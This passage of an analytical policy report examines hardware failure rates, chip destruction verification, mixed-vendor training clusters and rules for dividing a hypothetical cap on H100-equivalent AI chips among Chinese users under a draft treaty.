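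China Telecom has also published the most detailed fault data. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training models of 35 billion and 115 billion parameters on up to 8,000 Ascend chips. It lists 184 hardware faults during pretraining. Optical modules, which connect servers through fibre cables, caused 36 and high-bandwidth memory caused 33, while only eight were in the processors' cores or the chips generally. After the team improved inspections and recovery, "core cluster hardware" failed once every four days on average, and weekly uptime stayed above 99%.

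At one failure every four days, 184 faults would take about two years to accumulate. Either most of the listed faults don't count as core hardware failures, or faults were much more frequent in the early months. The longest gap between core hardware failures was 21 days, but the longest uninterrupted session lasted only 12, so other problems must also have stopped the training.

Wang and colleagues don't give a period for the 184 faults, but the amount of training allows a rough estimate. Training both models on 10 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. At the reported utilisation of about 34%, and with a peak of 376 trillion operations per second, that is about 810,000 days of work for one chip:

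184 faults ÷ 810,000 chip-days ≈ 1.8 faults per 1,000 eight-chip servers per day

Meta's rate for hardware-related interruptions is also about 1.8, since 78% of its interruptions had hardware causes. The match is partly luck, because the Ascend rate would be 2.4 if the list covers only the larger model, and lower if idle time were counted. Some faults may also not have stopped training. Even so, the figures give no sign that these Ascend servers failed many times as often as Nvidia's.

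*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, a small outside study, describes recurring faults on a server with 16 Ascend chips, where the service sometimes crashed under sustained load. Its author, Zheng Yu, used a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Yu attributes the faults to software errors in Huawei's library of precompiled operations, but gives no failure rate.

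Domestic clusters are now large enough for failures to waste much of their computing time. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that Sugon exhibited a 100,000-chip system in July. Meta's original method lost more than half its time at that scale.

### The failed DeepSeek training run

The Financial Times revealed in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Regulators had encouraged the company to switch from Nvidia after it released R1 that January, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

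The headline of SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) attributes the delay to faulty chips. But SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*, a forum summary of the Financial Times article, lists stability problems, slower connections between chips and inferior software. None of these accounts gives a failure rate or the number of chips DeepSeek used.

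Large training runs on Ascend chips were possible. China Telecom had trained its 115-billion-parameter model on them by July 2025. In December, Liu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) on training a model with more than a trillion parameters on 8,192 Ascend devices. They had adapted the model's design to the hardware and checked its calculations against other platforms before the full run. DeepSeek may have had more trouble because its models use less common designs. Yu found in 2026 that Ascend software was least mature for the unusual parts of a later DeepSeek model, including its experts and attention method.

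### Whether spare chips count

Operators keep spare chips so that a failed server doesn't hold up a job. Meta keeps some on standby because finding replacements could otherwise take up to five minutes, and the *SIGMA* team reserved 3.37% of its cluster as backups. The number of servers out of service at any time depends on how fast the operator can repair them:

servers out of service = failures per day × days needed for each repair

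The *SIGMA* team initially took about 116 hours to return a server to use. If each of the 5.52 daily disruptions removed one eight-chip server, about 27 servers, or 13% of the cluster, would have been out of service at any time. The team later cut the repair time to 12 hours, which would reduce the share out of service to 1.4% at the same failure rate.

Standby chips should count in full under a capacity cap, because they are already installed and could start another job within minutes. If they were exempt, an owner could label a tenth of its fleet as spares and run a separate job on them. Boxed chips would have to be installed first, but the owner could do that after the inspectors leave. An agreement could reasonably exempt boxed chips only if inspectors have sealed the boxes, and let owners exchange a failed chip for a sealed one.

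A simpler rule would exempt a fixed share, such as 3%, of each user's chips as spares. Based on ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips inside China, a 3% exemption would cover about 55,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a very large training cluster.

### When a broken chip leaves the count

A job can fail even when no chip is broken. In Meta's data, software bugs, maintenance, reboots and operating-system faults caused about a quarter of interruptions. *MCCL* (2026) describes "gray failures", in which a component keeps working but slows down. Huawei's cluster software, MindCluster, can isolate a suspect chip and, since April 2026, return it to service automatically. If isolation removed a chip from the count, an owner could isolate chips before an inspection to lower its total, then restore them afterwards.

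The draft treaty strictly counts broken chips against a user's allowance until inspectors certify their destruction, but these chips would take up little of the allowance if inspectors come often. If 0.5% of chips fail beyond repair each month and inspectors visit every three months, dead chips would take up 1.5% of the allowance just before a visit and about half that on average. Inspectors could reduce this share further by sealing dead chips in storage and removing them from the count before destroying them.

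Chips that are broken but repairable are harder to classify. The safest rule is to keep counting them, because an inspector can't easily tell whether a repair is impossible or merely expensive. The rule penalises users who wait a long time for parts, but it also gives users a reason to surrender chips they don't expect to repair.

### Showing that a chip is destroyed

Under the START I treaty, the United States cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open, where satellites could photograph them. Chips are too small to check this way, so inspectors would have to watch them being destroyed or examine the remains.

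The main risk is that an owner could put a working chip's serial number on a dead chip, present the dead chip for destruction and keep using the working one. Many chips store an identifier electronically, which inspectors could compare with the label if the chip still powers up. Where that isn't possible, they could open a random sample and check the logic dies against the declared model. A matching model wouldn't prove that the serial number was genuine, so inspectors would also need to look for the supposedly destroyed chip elsewhere in the fleet.

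Crushing a dead chip's logic dies would be enough under a cap on operations, because those dies do the arithmetic. China might want to salvage any high-bandwidth memory that still works, since it is scarce. An agreement that limited only operations could allow this, but if it also limited memory bandwidth, inspectors would have to track the salvaged memory too.

If 2% of the roughly 4.8 million chips inside China failed each year, inspectors would have to certify about 260 a day. A few central destruction sites would be more practical than visits to every data centre.

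### Smuggled chips that Nvidia will not service

Smuggled chips may wear out faster because their owners can't rely on the maker for repairs. ChinaTalk says that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how easily other engineers could fix them. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's chip stock does not subtract chips that have burnt out.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If half of the failures needed the vendor and each of those permanently disabled a chip, a fleet without vendor service would lose 11% to 26% of its chips in a year. This estimate is probably too high, since some failures affect cables or other replaceable parts, and owners can repair one broken server with parts from another.

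Even so, a smuggled H100 should count as one H100-equivalent for as long as it exists. It has the same peak speed as a legal one while it works, and inspectors couldn't verify a claim that nobody in China can repair it. Counting it as less than one would also reward smuggling, because a user could fit more smuggled chips than legal ones into the same allowance.

Owners would have to declare a smuggled chip before they could get credit for destroying it. Many would hesitate if the serial number could lead prosecutors to their supplier. One solution would be to let owners surrender broken chips without saying where the chips came from, provided the chips were already in the declared total. Without that condition, an owner could bring in a dead chip from abroad and claim credit for it even though it had never counted toward the total.

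### Idle and failed chips under the two kinds of cap

A capacity cap counts chips whether or not they are working, so failures reduce the amount of computation a user can do under it. Suppose two users each have 1,000 H100-equivalents and run them at 40% utilisation, but one has 95% availability and the other 75%. Both use the same amount of capacity, but in a year the first completes 1.2 × 10^25 operations and the second 9.4 × 10^24, or 21% less. A chip also counts against the cap while it waits for repair or for its next job.

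Under a usage cap, by contrast, each user might be allowed 9 × 10^24 operations. The first could finish them in 277 days. The second, with a less reliable cluster, might need 351 days but could still use its full allowance.

A usage cap could still count some operations caused by failures, because chips repeat work after returning to a checkpoint. In the 50,000-chip example, repeated work takes 5% of the time and useful work 75%, so the chips perform nearly 7% more operations than the model needs. Counters on the chips would include the repeated operations, while a calculation from the model's size and training data would leave them out. Exempting repeated operations would be fairer to users of unreliable chips, but a company could then hide extra training by describing it as recovery from a failure.

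## Combining different chips in one job

Chips from different companies can be added together in H100-equivalents whether or not they can work together. A mixed fleet is all the different chips that one user or country holds, and those chips may never exchange any data. A mixed cluster is a set of different makes of chip working on one job, such as a single training run. China certainly has a mixed fleet, but mixed clusters are harder to build, and large training runs on domestic chips, such as the one for Huawei's Pangu Ultra, have typically used one make.

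### Three ways to divide a training run

Engineers usually divide a large training run in several ways at once. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the training text. After every step, the groups combine their updates so that the copies stay identical. Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer among several chips, which must combine their partial results before they can continue. Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers into stages, as Huawei did with Pangu Ultra.

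Pipeline parallelism needs the least communication. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers. To pass a text of 4,096 tokens from one stage to the next at 16 bits, the chips send:

4,096 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 67 megabytes

With tensor parallelism, the chips have to combine results of this size twice in every layer, or 160 times in one forward pass. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a training system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, therefore uses data and tensor parallelism only among chips of the same make. Chips of different makes exchange data only at the boundaries between pipeline stages. Other mixed-cluster projects do the same.

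### Even and uneven splits

Suppose a model has 32 layers. A fast group of chips takes 1 millisecond to put a small batch of text through one layer, and a slow group takes 2. Once the pipeline is full, the two groups work on different batches at the same time, so the slower stage sets the pace:

time per batch = the longest of (layers in a stage × time per layer)

Working separately, the fast group would finish 31.3 batches per second and the slow group 15.6, or 46.9 in total. The table shows how many batches per second they finish together, ignoring the time needed to fill the pipeline and send data.

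| Layers, fast and slow | Time, fast and slow | Batches per second | Share of the separate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 16 and 32 ms | 31.3 | 67% |
| 21 and 11 | 21 and 22 ms | 45.5 | 97% |
| 12 and 20 | 12 and 40 ms | 25.0 | 53% |

With an even split, the two groups finish only as many batches as the fast group would alone, so the slow group adds nothing. Moving five layers to the fast group recovers most of the loss. The last row shows the case where the fast chips have enough memory for only 12 layers. The slow group then has to take the other 20, which is worse than an even split.

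Experiments show the same effect on a smaller scale. In *HETHUB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) cut the time for a training step from 507 to 412 milliseconds by dividing the layers unevenly. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, which used 1,408 chips of two makes, an even split made each step 26% longer.

The order of the stages also matters, because chips in the early stages start several batches before any results come back and have to store intermediate results for all of them. *H2* therefore puts the chips with the most memory first. In the paper's illustration, 16 chips of one make hold a model's first 14 layers, in one stage of eight layers and one of six, and four chips of another make hold the last four.

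### Communication between makes

Each chipmaker supplies its own library for moving data between chips, such as Nvidia's NCCL or AMD's RCCL, and the libraries are incompatible. The simplest workaround is to copy the data into a server's ordinary memory, send it over the network and copy it onto the other chip. A faster method lets the network card read and write the chips' memory directly.

In *H2*, direct transfer reduced the delay about tenfold on average. But when the team used the slower method in a large run, each training step took only 10% longer, because the chips could calculate during many of the transfers. Xu and colleagues linked their two makes of chip at 25 gigabits per second, an eighth of the speed they used within each make.

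Getting chips from different makers to communicate at all can be harder than making the communication fast. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that training often hung during development, although the two makers' libraries have similar interfaces. Newer software is meant to make this easier. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses communication in clusters with chips from several makers. Tom's Hardware's *HetCCL makes clustered Nvidia and AMD AI accelerators play nice* describes a library of the same name that replaces the makers' own libraries, apparently without changes to an application's code.

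Different makes of chip can also produce slightly different results, because they add numbers in different orders and so round them differently. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of four makes and compared the training error with that on an Nvidia A100. The average difference ranged from 0.4% to 1.2%, within the team's limit of 1.5%. This is reassuring, but 300 steps is very short compared with a full training run.

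### What the experiments measured

A result of 98% can mean different things depending on the baseline. Some experiments compare a mixed cluster's output with the combined output of its parts, measured separately, while others compare it with the output of one make of chip alone.

*HETHUB* is an early example of the first approach. Its cluster had 128 AMD chips and 640 chips of a make the paper calls "accelerator A". When training Llama 2 70B on one make, each AMD chip performed 93.8 trillion useful operations per second and each of the others 48.1 trillion. The weighted average is:

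(128 × 93.8 + 640 × 48.1) ÷ 768 = 55.7 trillion

The mixed cluster reached at most 51.1 trillion operations per second per chip, or 92% of that average. (The 97.49% in the paper's abstract matches a different test, which paired AMD chips with another make.) The 8% loss is large compared with what the AMD chips contributed. At these rates, adding them to the 640 other chips raised total output by about 8,500 trillion operations per second, only 71% of the 12,000 trillion they would have performed on their own.

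*H2* also uses the chips' total output when run separately as its baseline. Tang and colleagues trained a 100-billion-parameter model on four unnamed makes, first on 256 chips of each make separately and then on mixed clusters. The mixed cluster produced 109% of the baseline with three makes and 104% with four. A mixed cluster can exceed 100% because each make can take the stages that suit it. For example, chips with little memory often have to repeat calculations, but in a late stage they may have room to store the results.

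These results depended on larger batches. The three-make cluster processed 6 million tokens per step and the four-make cluster 8 million, while each make alone had processed 2 million. With the batch held at 2 million, the results fell to 90% and 77%. At the same batch size, each chip in a larger cluster has less work and spends more of each step waiting. Developers can't always enlarge the batch, since very large batches can make training less efficient.

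The fourth make's 256 chips produced about 25,500 tokens per second alone, but adding them to the mixed cluster at the fixed batch size raised its output by only about 9,600, from 74,900 to 84,500.

Hu and colleagues connected a server of eight Nvidia H200s to one of eight AMD MI325Xs and trained two small language models for 500 steps. The mixed system reached 98.2% of the Nvidia server's throughput on one model and 94.4% on the other. These are presumably rates per chip, because otherwise 16 chips would have done less work than eight. If so, the mixed system delivered about 99% and 98% of the two servers' combined output, since the AMD server was only slightly slower than the Nvidia one. The team gave the AMD chips fewer layers and warned that dividing the layers badly could make the mixed system slower than either server alone.

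Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) report the worst result in *MemX*. They trained Llama 2 7B on two makes of chip, one with 32 gigabytes of memory per chip and the other with 64. The chips' specifications match those the paper gives for Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B. Dividing the model's 32 layers by measured speed put 21 on the 32-gigabyte make, which exceeded its memory. Putting 8 layers on that make and 24 on the other fitted, but the system achieved only 55 trillion operations per second, compared with 70 trillion for the 32-gigabyte make alone and 86 trillion for the 64-gigabyte make alone. Meng and colleagues conclude that the mixed system delivered 35% of the combined 156 trillion.

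That figure is probably too low. According to the paper, the 64-gigabyte make was the bottleneck, while the other was busy 41% of the time. That implies a total of about 115 trillion (86 + 0.41 × 70), or 74% of the sum of the standalone speeds. The reported 55 trillion is about half of this, so it may be an average per chip. If so, the two makes together delivered about 110 trillion, or 71% of the sum. The standalone speeds are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the 32-gigabyte make trains 1.9 times as fast as the other. The example shows that memory can prevent a balanced split, but it is weak evidence for a loss as large as 65%.

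| Experiment | Chips | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | 128 AMD, 640 of another make | Sum of both makes | 92% |
| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | 256 each of three makes | Sum of all three | 109%, or 90% at a fixed batch size |
| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | 256 each of four makes | Sum of all four | 104%, or 77% at a fixed batch size |
| Hu and colleagues, February 2026 | 8 Nvidia, 8 AMD | Nvidia alone | 98% and 94% |
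| Meng and colleagues, October 2026 | Two makes | Sum of both makes | 35% reported, probably about 71% |

The rest of *MemX* tests software that searches for a good way to divide a model. On 20 chips of three makes, the software predicted the time per step with an average error of 12%. The results for 40 and 60 chips are simulations. None of the four papers describes a complete training run on the scale of Pangu Ultra, so it is unclear how well a mixed cluster would perform over several months.

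### FlagOS and what "support" means

정 reports that FlagOS supports chips from 21 makers. Lin Yonghua, chief engineer of the Beijing academy that helped develop it, says in CCTV+'s *China-AI Open-source System/Release* (2026) that models can't easily run across different chips because each make has its own architecture and software. FlagOS is meant to solve this with a shared library of basic operations, a compiler that translates programs for each chip, a communication library and a framework for dividing large jobs.

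The savings in labour could be large. In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese news site 财经网, Lin said developers used to need a separate team for each make of chip, but a small community team can now adapt a model to 12 chips. A chipmaker can connect its hardware to the main AI frameworks with one or two engineers in two or three weeks. Lin started FlagOS and has reason to promote it, but the claim is plausible because much of the work is the same for every chip.

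Performance still varies between makes of chip. According to 中华网's *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026), an automatic tool produced 765 new operations in one quarter, of which 416 (54%) gave accurate results on at least five domestic chips and ran at 80% or more of the speed of the chipmakers' own versions. FlagOS also doubled the throughput of one recent model on Huawei's older Ascend 910B, according to the same report. Gains like this let owners get more from old chips that already count toward a capacity cap.

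Support for 21 makers shows that developers can move a model from one make to another, but not that chips from all 21 can train a model together. When FlagOS adapted the model GLM-5.2 to chips from Moore Threads, Alibaba's T-Head, MetaX and Hygon, it released a separate version for each chip. Pooling different makes depends on the communication library, FlagCX. In April 2026, FlagOS listed 11 makers' communication libraries that FlagCX could use. Even for those makes, a list of working functions doesn't show how fast a mixed cluster would run.

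### When capacities add up

Inference is the easiest case. A company can put a copy of its model on each make of chip and send each request to whichever copy is free. The copies don't need to exchange data, so their outputs add up. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their chips to SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B by the day of its release. If "9B" means 9 billion parameters, the model takes up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fits on a single chip from many makers.

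Running a larger model requires a minimum number of chips. Ten chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, for example, couldn't hold one copy of DeepSeek-R1. Their owner could still use them for separate runs of smaller models or small training experiments.

For one large training run, a small stock of another make may be worth nothing. Suppose that a mixed cluster delivers a share e of its parts' combined output, and that the added chips alone could do s times as much work as the main cluster. Adding them speeds up the run only if:

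(1 + s) × e > 1

At *HETHUB*'s 92%, s must exceed about 9%. An owner of 10,000 H100s would therefore gain nothing from adding 800 H100-equivalents of another make, even if both makes had the same utilisation. The loss might be smaller when only a few chips differ, so 9% is a rough guide.

Several medium-sized stocks lose more. Suppose a user has 10,000 H100-equivalents and needs to train a model with 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation:

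| The user's chips | Time for one run |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents of one make | 29 days |
| Five makes with 2,000 each, pooled at 90% | 33 days |
| One of the five stocks working alone | 146 days |

If the five stocks can't work together, the user could still complete five such runs in 146 days, one on each make of chip. A uniform cluster would do the same total work in that time, but it could finish the first model in about a month. Separate stocks are much less useful to a developer trying to finish one model quickly than to a university with many small projects.

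H100-equivalents wouldn't accurately measure output even if different chips could be pooled perfectly. *H2* compares a mixed cluster with the speed each make actually achieves, rather than its peak speed. One of the four makes had at least 1.5 times the peak speed of another but processed only 69% as many tokens per chip, mainly because it had half as much memory. It would use more of an allowance based on peak speed despite doing less work, whether or not it shared a job with other chips.

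### Should a cap count chips that can't work together?

A national cap should count incompatible chips in full. They can still run models for users and train separate models, so they add to the country's computing power. Software can also connect them later without changing the hardware. Inspectors could test whether two makes work together today, but a failed test might mean only that the owner had removed the necessary software. A discount for incompatible chips would reward owners for keeping them apart. It would also be easy to exploit, since two owners could swap chips after the count so that each had a single make.

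A simple total of different chips can overstate how large a training run a country could carry out, but the error is probably modest for China as a whole. If nearly all the smuggled chips are Nvidia's, Nvidia and Huawei account for about 1.6 million of the 1.82 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China, or 88%. Chips from the same maker are easier to combine, even across generations. For example, Huawei's HIXL data-transfer library has supported mixing three generations of its hardware since April 2026. The division of chips among many owners and sites probably limits China's largest possible run more than incompatibility between makers does.

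Rules for individual clusters and training runs can deal with that limit directly. The US rule on remote access already counts linked data centres together, and a register could record which chips share a network. The draft treaty's limit on training runs would apply however many makes of chip the developer used.

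## Rules for dividing the cap among Chinese users

Once a cap limits how many H100-equivalents China may hold, Beijing has to decide how to divide them among users. Published proposals offer little guidance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four set thresholds, and these apply to particular activities, such as training runs above 10^24 operations, rather than dividing a national total among users. The cap, the two users and the four rules compared here are therefore hypothetical, and the conclusions are inferences rather than findings from a study.

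### Two users and one cap

User A is a state-funded operator that has to use domestic chips, and it owns 100,000 Ascend 910Cs. User B is a private firm with 60,000 Nvidia H200s and 40,000 older Ascend 910Bs. On peak speed, a 910C counts as about 0.76 H100-equivalents, an H200 as 1 and a 910B as about 0.335:

- A: 100,000 × 0.76 = 76,000 H100-equivalents
- B: 60,000 × 1 + 40,000 × 0.335 = 73,400 H100-equivalents

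Suppose that workloads reach 30% utilisation on domestic chips and 40% on imported ones, both within the range that developers have reported, and that neither user loses time to failures. Their useful work, expressed as H100s running at full speed, is then:

- A: 76,000 × 30% = 22,800
- B: 60,000 × 40% + 13,400 × 30% = 28,020

A has 4% more counted capacity, but B does 23% more work. This reversal depends on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

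| Assumption | A's work | B's work | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on domestic chips, 40% on imported | 22,800 | 28,000 | B by 23% |
| Domestic chips reach 93% of the imported rate | 28,300 | 29,000 | B by 3% |
| 40% on all chips | 30,400 | 29,400 | A by 4% |
| 52% on domestic chips, 43% on imported | 39,500 | 32,800 | A by 21% |
| 30% and 40%, with availability of 80% for A and 90% for B | 18,200 | 25,200 | B by 38% |
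| 30% and 40%, on 8-bit floating-point work | 11,400 | 26,000 | B by 128% |

China Telecom's team reported the 93% for its tuned 910Cs. The 52% comes from Huawei's Pangu Ultra and the 43% from Meta's Llama 3.1. In the last row, the Ascend chips have half their usual factors because they have no 8-bit floating-point mode. If nothing else changes, B stays ahead as long as utilisation on domestic chips is below about 96% of utilisation on imported ones (60,000 ÷ 62,600).

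Now suppose that A and B together may hold only 100,000 H100-equivalents. They have 149,400, so they must give up about a third. Four rules for sharing the loss give these results at 30% and 40% utilisation:

| Rule | A's capacity | B's capacity | A's work | B's work | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment by peak | 50,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| Fixed correction per model | 57,100 | 42,900 | 17,100 | 17,100 | 34,300 |
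| Benchmark, honest scores | 57,100 | 42,900 | 17,100 | 17,100 | 34,300 |
| Benchmark, A pretends to reach only 20% | 66,700 | 33,300 | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33,300 |
| Equal metered operations | 57,100 | 42,900 | 17,100 | 17,100 | 34,300 |

### Equal treatment by peak

If each user may hold 50,000 H100-equivalents, A keeps about 65,800 of its 910Cs. An H200 does a third more work per unit of allowance, so B keeps 50,000 H200s and gives up the other 10,000 along with all of its 910Bs. B's lead over A grows from 23% to 33% because B can drop its least productive chips, while A has only one kind of chip.

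This is the easiest rule to check. Officials need the number and model of each user's chips, which a register for foreign inspectors would list anyway, and they don't have to measure workloads.

A company could still exploit the rule by splitting into two firms and claiming two allowances. Beijing might prevent this by allocating the cap in proportion to what each user held on a past date, but users who expected the cap would stock up on cheap chips beforehand. For example, B's 910Bs would raise its share of the combined capacity from 44.1% to 49.1%, and its allowance from 44,100 to 49,100 H100-equivalents. B could then discard the 910Bs and fill the extra 5,000 with H200s.

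### A fixed correction for each chip model

Beijing could instead multiply each domestic chip's factor by 0.75, the ratio of the two utilisation rates (30% ÷ 40%). For internal purposes a 910C would count as 0.57 and a 910B as 0.25, while an H200 would still count as 1.

Giving each user 50,000 of these corrected units would break the cap. A could hold 66,700 H100-equivalents of peak capacity (50,000 ÷ 0.75), which would bring the national total to 116,700. To stay within 100,000, each user can have only 42,857 corrected units:

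- A: 42,857 ÷ 0.75 = 57,143 H100-equivalents of peak
- B: 42,857 ÷ 1 = 42,857 H100-equivalents of peak

The two users then do equal amounts of work, but together they do 2% less than under equal peak shares, because each H100-equivalent moved from B to A delivers 0.3 H100s of work instead of 0.4.

This rule benefits users of domestic chips, especially those whose software is better than the correction factor allows for. If A raised its utilisation to 40% while the factor stayed at 0.75, A would do a third more work than B.

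Officials would have to check each user's peak capacity as well as its corrected total, because users can change their mix of chips. Suppose B stays within its 42,857 corrected units, as the internal rule requires, but keeps all 40,000 910Bs and only 32,807 H200s. Its peak capacity rises to 46,207 H100-equivalents, which brings the national total to 103,350 and puts China over the cap.

Most gaming would happen before the correction factors were set. Users would submit poor results for the chips they own, and chipmakers might help them if a low rating made their products more attractive under the cap. Afterwards, users would look for chip models whose correction had become too generous.

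### Shares set by a benchmark

Officials could measure users directly with a benchmark, by timing a standard job on each user's chips. They would then give more capacity to users with lower scores, so that everyone could do about the same amount of work. With honest scores of 30% and 40%, this gives the same result as the fixed correction.

The choice of job could change that result considerably. A 910C's memory bandwidth is 3.2 TB/s and an H200's is 4.8 TB/s, so a 910C can do at most two-thirds as much as an H200 on a job limited by memory. On arithmetic-heavy 8-bit floating-point work, it can do at most 38% as much. If each user received enough chips to get the same score at these upper bounds, A's share of the cap would be 53% with the memory-limited job and 67% with the arithmetic-heavy one.

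A rule that rewards low scores is also easy to exploit. If A ran the test with bad settings and scored 20%, it would receive 66,700 H100-equivalents. At its true utilisation of 30%, it would do 17% more work than if it had tested honestly, and B would do 22% less. Officials would have to supervise the tests, choose the servers at random and decide who tunes the software. Even then, they could not easily tell an incompetent team from one that was underperforming on purpose.

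Using the best score any user has achieved on a chip model would remove most of this incentive, since a user could no longer raise its share by reporting a poor result of its own. Regulators face a similar choice in carbon markets. The Shanghai government's *上海市2026年度碳排放配额分配方案*, a draft plan for the city's carbon allowances that also covers data centres, would move aviation from a "historical intensity" method to an industry benchmark. The historical intensity method bases a company's allowance on its own past emissions per unit of output, which favours companies that were inefficient, while a benchmark applies one standard to the whole industry.

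Beijing could also reverse the rule and give more capacity to users with higher scores. If capacity were proportional to utilisation, A would get 42,900 H100-equivalents and B 57,100, and total work would rise to 35,700. This would encourage good software, but it would penalise A for using chips that the state made it buy.

### Metered operations

Beijing could ration the operations that users carry out. An equal ration that matches the work under the fixed correction would be:

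17,143 × 989 × 10^12 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 5.3 × 10^26 operations a year each

Low utilisation would no longer use up a user's allowance, but each user would still need enough hardware to use its full ration. If each had 50,000 H100-equivalents, A could perform only 4.7 × 10^26 operations in a year, leaving about an eighth of its ration unused, while B would reach its limit after 313 days. Equal rations therefore help A only if it also gets more hardware, as it would under the fixed correction.

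Metering would help users with irregular needs more. A university that needs a large cluster for two months could use its ration on someone else's chips without owning any. Metering would also suit a shared system such as the proposed national network, where operators would hold the hardware and their customers would hold rations.

Officials would have to verify records of use, which is much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues think robust checks on chip use will probably require ongoing physical access at first, and hope tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the number of inspections. A Chinese regulator could get physical access more easily than foreign inspectors, so metering is more plausible as an internal rule than as an international one.

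A user could understate its metered use by keeping some jobs out of the logs or mislabelling them as exempt. If next year's ration depended on this year's use, the user could also run pointless calculations in December to avoid a cut.

### Do users with weaker chips deserve a larger allowance?

Three of the rules can give A more than half of the cap. The argument for doing so, which is a reconstruction and not the stated position of any government, has five steps:

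1. The state requires A to use domestic chips, so A did not choose the handicap.
2. Those chips do less useful work per unit of counted capacity than the chips B may use.
3. A fair division gives users similar amounts of useful work, not similar peak speeds.
4. When the state imposes a handicap for a national purpose, the nation should bear the cost.
5. A larger allowance is a suitable way to pay that cost.

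If all five are right, A should get a larger nominal allowance than B, or about 57,100 H100-equivalents in the example.

A had no choice if it is a ministry or university that must follow the rules. That claim is weaker if A is a company that accepted state money with conditions attached. B may not have had a free choice either, since Beijing's import controls could be why it owns 910Bs. Compensating every owner of domestic chips would also compensate firms that bought them because they were cheap or subsidised.

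The claim about useful work is empirical, and the evidence varies too much to support a single number. In DeepSeek's tests, the Ascend 950DT even produced more text per unit of peak speed than Nvidia's B200.

People could reasonably reject the third step. A government that wanted the most research from a fixed amount of computing power would give it to whoever used it best. In the example, it would let B keep all 60,000 H200s and leave A with 40,000 H100-equivalents. Together they would do the work of 36,000 H100s, 5% more than under the fixed correction, but A would do only half as much work as B. The choice between equal access and maximum output is political and can't be made by calculating a conversion factor.

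Beijing already seems to accept the fourth step. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that local governments had increased electricity subsidies after technology groups complained to regulators about the cost of using domestic chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) names Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the companies whose costs had risen after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips that September. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered the discounts, but not to data centres with foreign chips.

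These subsidies also cast doubt on the fifth step, because they compensate users with money without changing their computing allowances. Wccftech, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less energy efficient than Nvidia's H20. The largest discount, 50%, would cover that gap.

Once a cap binds, money can still pay for engineers to improve utilisation. With an equal share of 50,000 H100-equivalents, A would have to raise its utilisation from 30% to about 34% to do as much work as it would with the larger allowance. This 14% improvement is slightly less than the 15% to 30% that China Telecom's team gained by changing its training system. A grant for software would therefore help A about as much as the extra allowance, and the improvement would last.

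This is also why a larger allowance risks rewarding poor software. A user that receives more chips because its programs are slow has less reason to fix them, while scarcity pushes developers to make their programs more efficient. Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, called the shortage of computing power the biggest constraint on the company's M4 model, 정 reports. Yan said MiniMax had redesigned the whole system, from the model's structure to the hardware, to use computing power more efficiently.

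The gap between domestic and imported chips is also likely to shrink. If r is utilisation on domestic chips divided by utilisation on imported ones, the share of the cap that lets A match B's work is:

A's share = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

At r = 0.75, this is 57%. At China Telecom's 93% it is 52%, and if domestic chips did better, as in the comparison of Pangu Ultra with Llama, it would be 45%. The Chinese government is trying to close the gap. In 2025 the industry ministry invited companies to apply for support in developing 22 technologies to make data centres faster, more reliable and more efficient by 2026, according to CSET's translation, *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology*. If the gap narrowed and officials didn't update the correction, it could keep favouring users who no longer needed it.

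The argument therefore supports temporary help for users that the state actually requires to use domestic chips, but not a permanent bonus for those chips. Each chip model would have its own correction, which would expire unless new evidence supported it.

### Changing the shares without changing the total

Foreign governments would object if compensation loosened the cap. The fixed correction would loosen it if China reported its total in corrected units. A register listing 50,000 units for A and 50,000 for B would appear to meet the cap, although the registered hardware had a peak capacity of 116,700 H100-equivalents.

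Beijing can avoid this by keeping the correction out of the international count. An inspector would see about 75,200 910Cs at A and 42,900 H200s at B:

75,200 × 0.76 + 42,900 × 1 ≈ 100,000

The total is the same as with equal shares, and the inspector doesn't need to know why A received more. Foreign governments might still worry about concentration, since one user with the whole allowance could do a much larger training run than any of ten users with a tenth each. A separate limit on training runs, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would address that better than foreign control over how China divides the cap.

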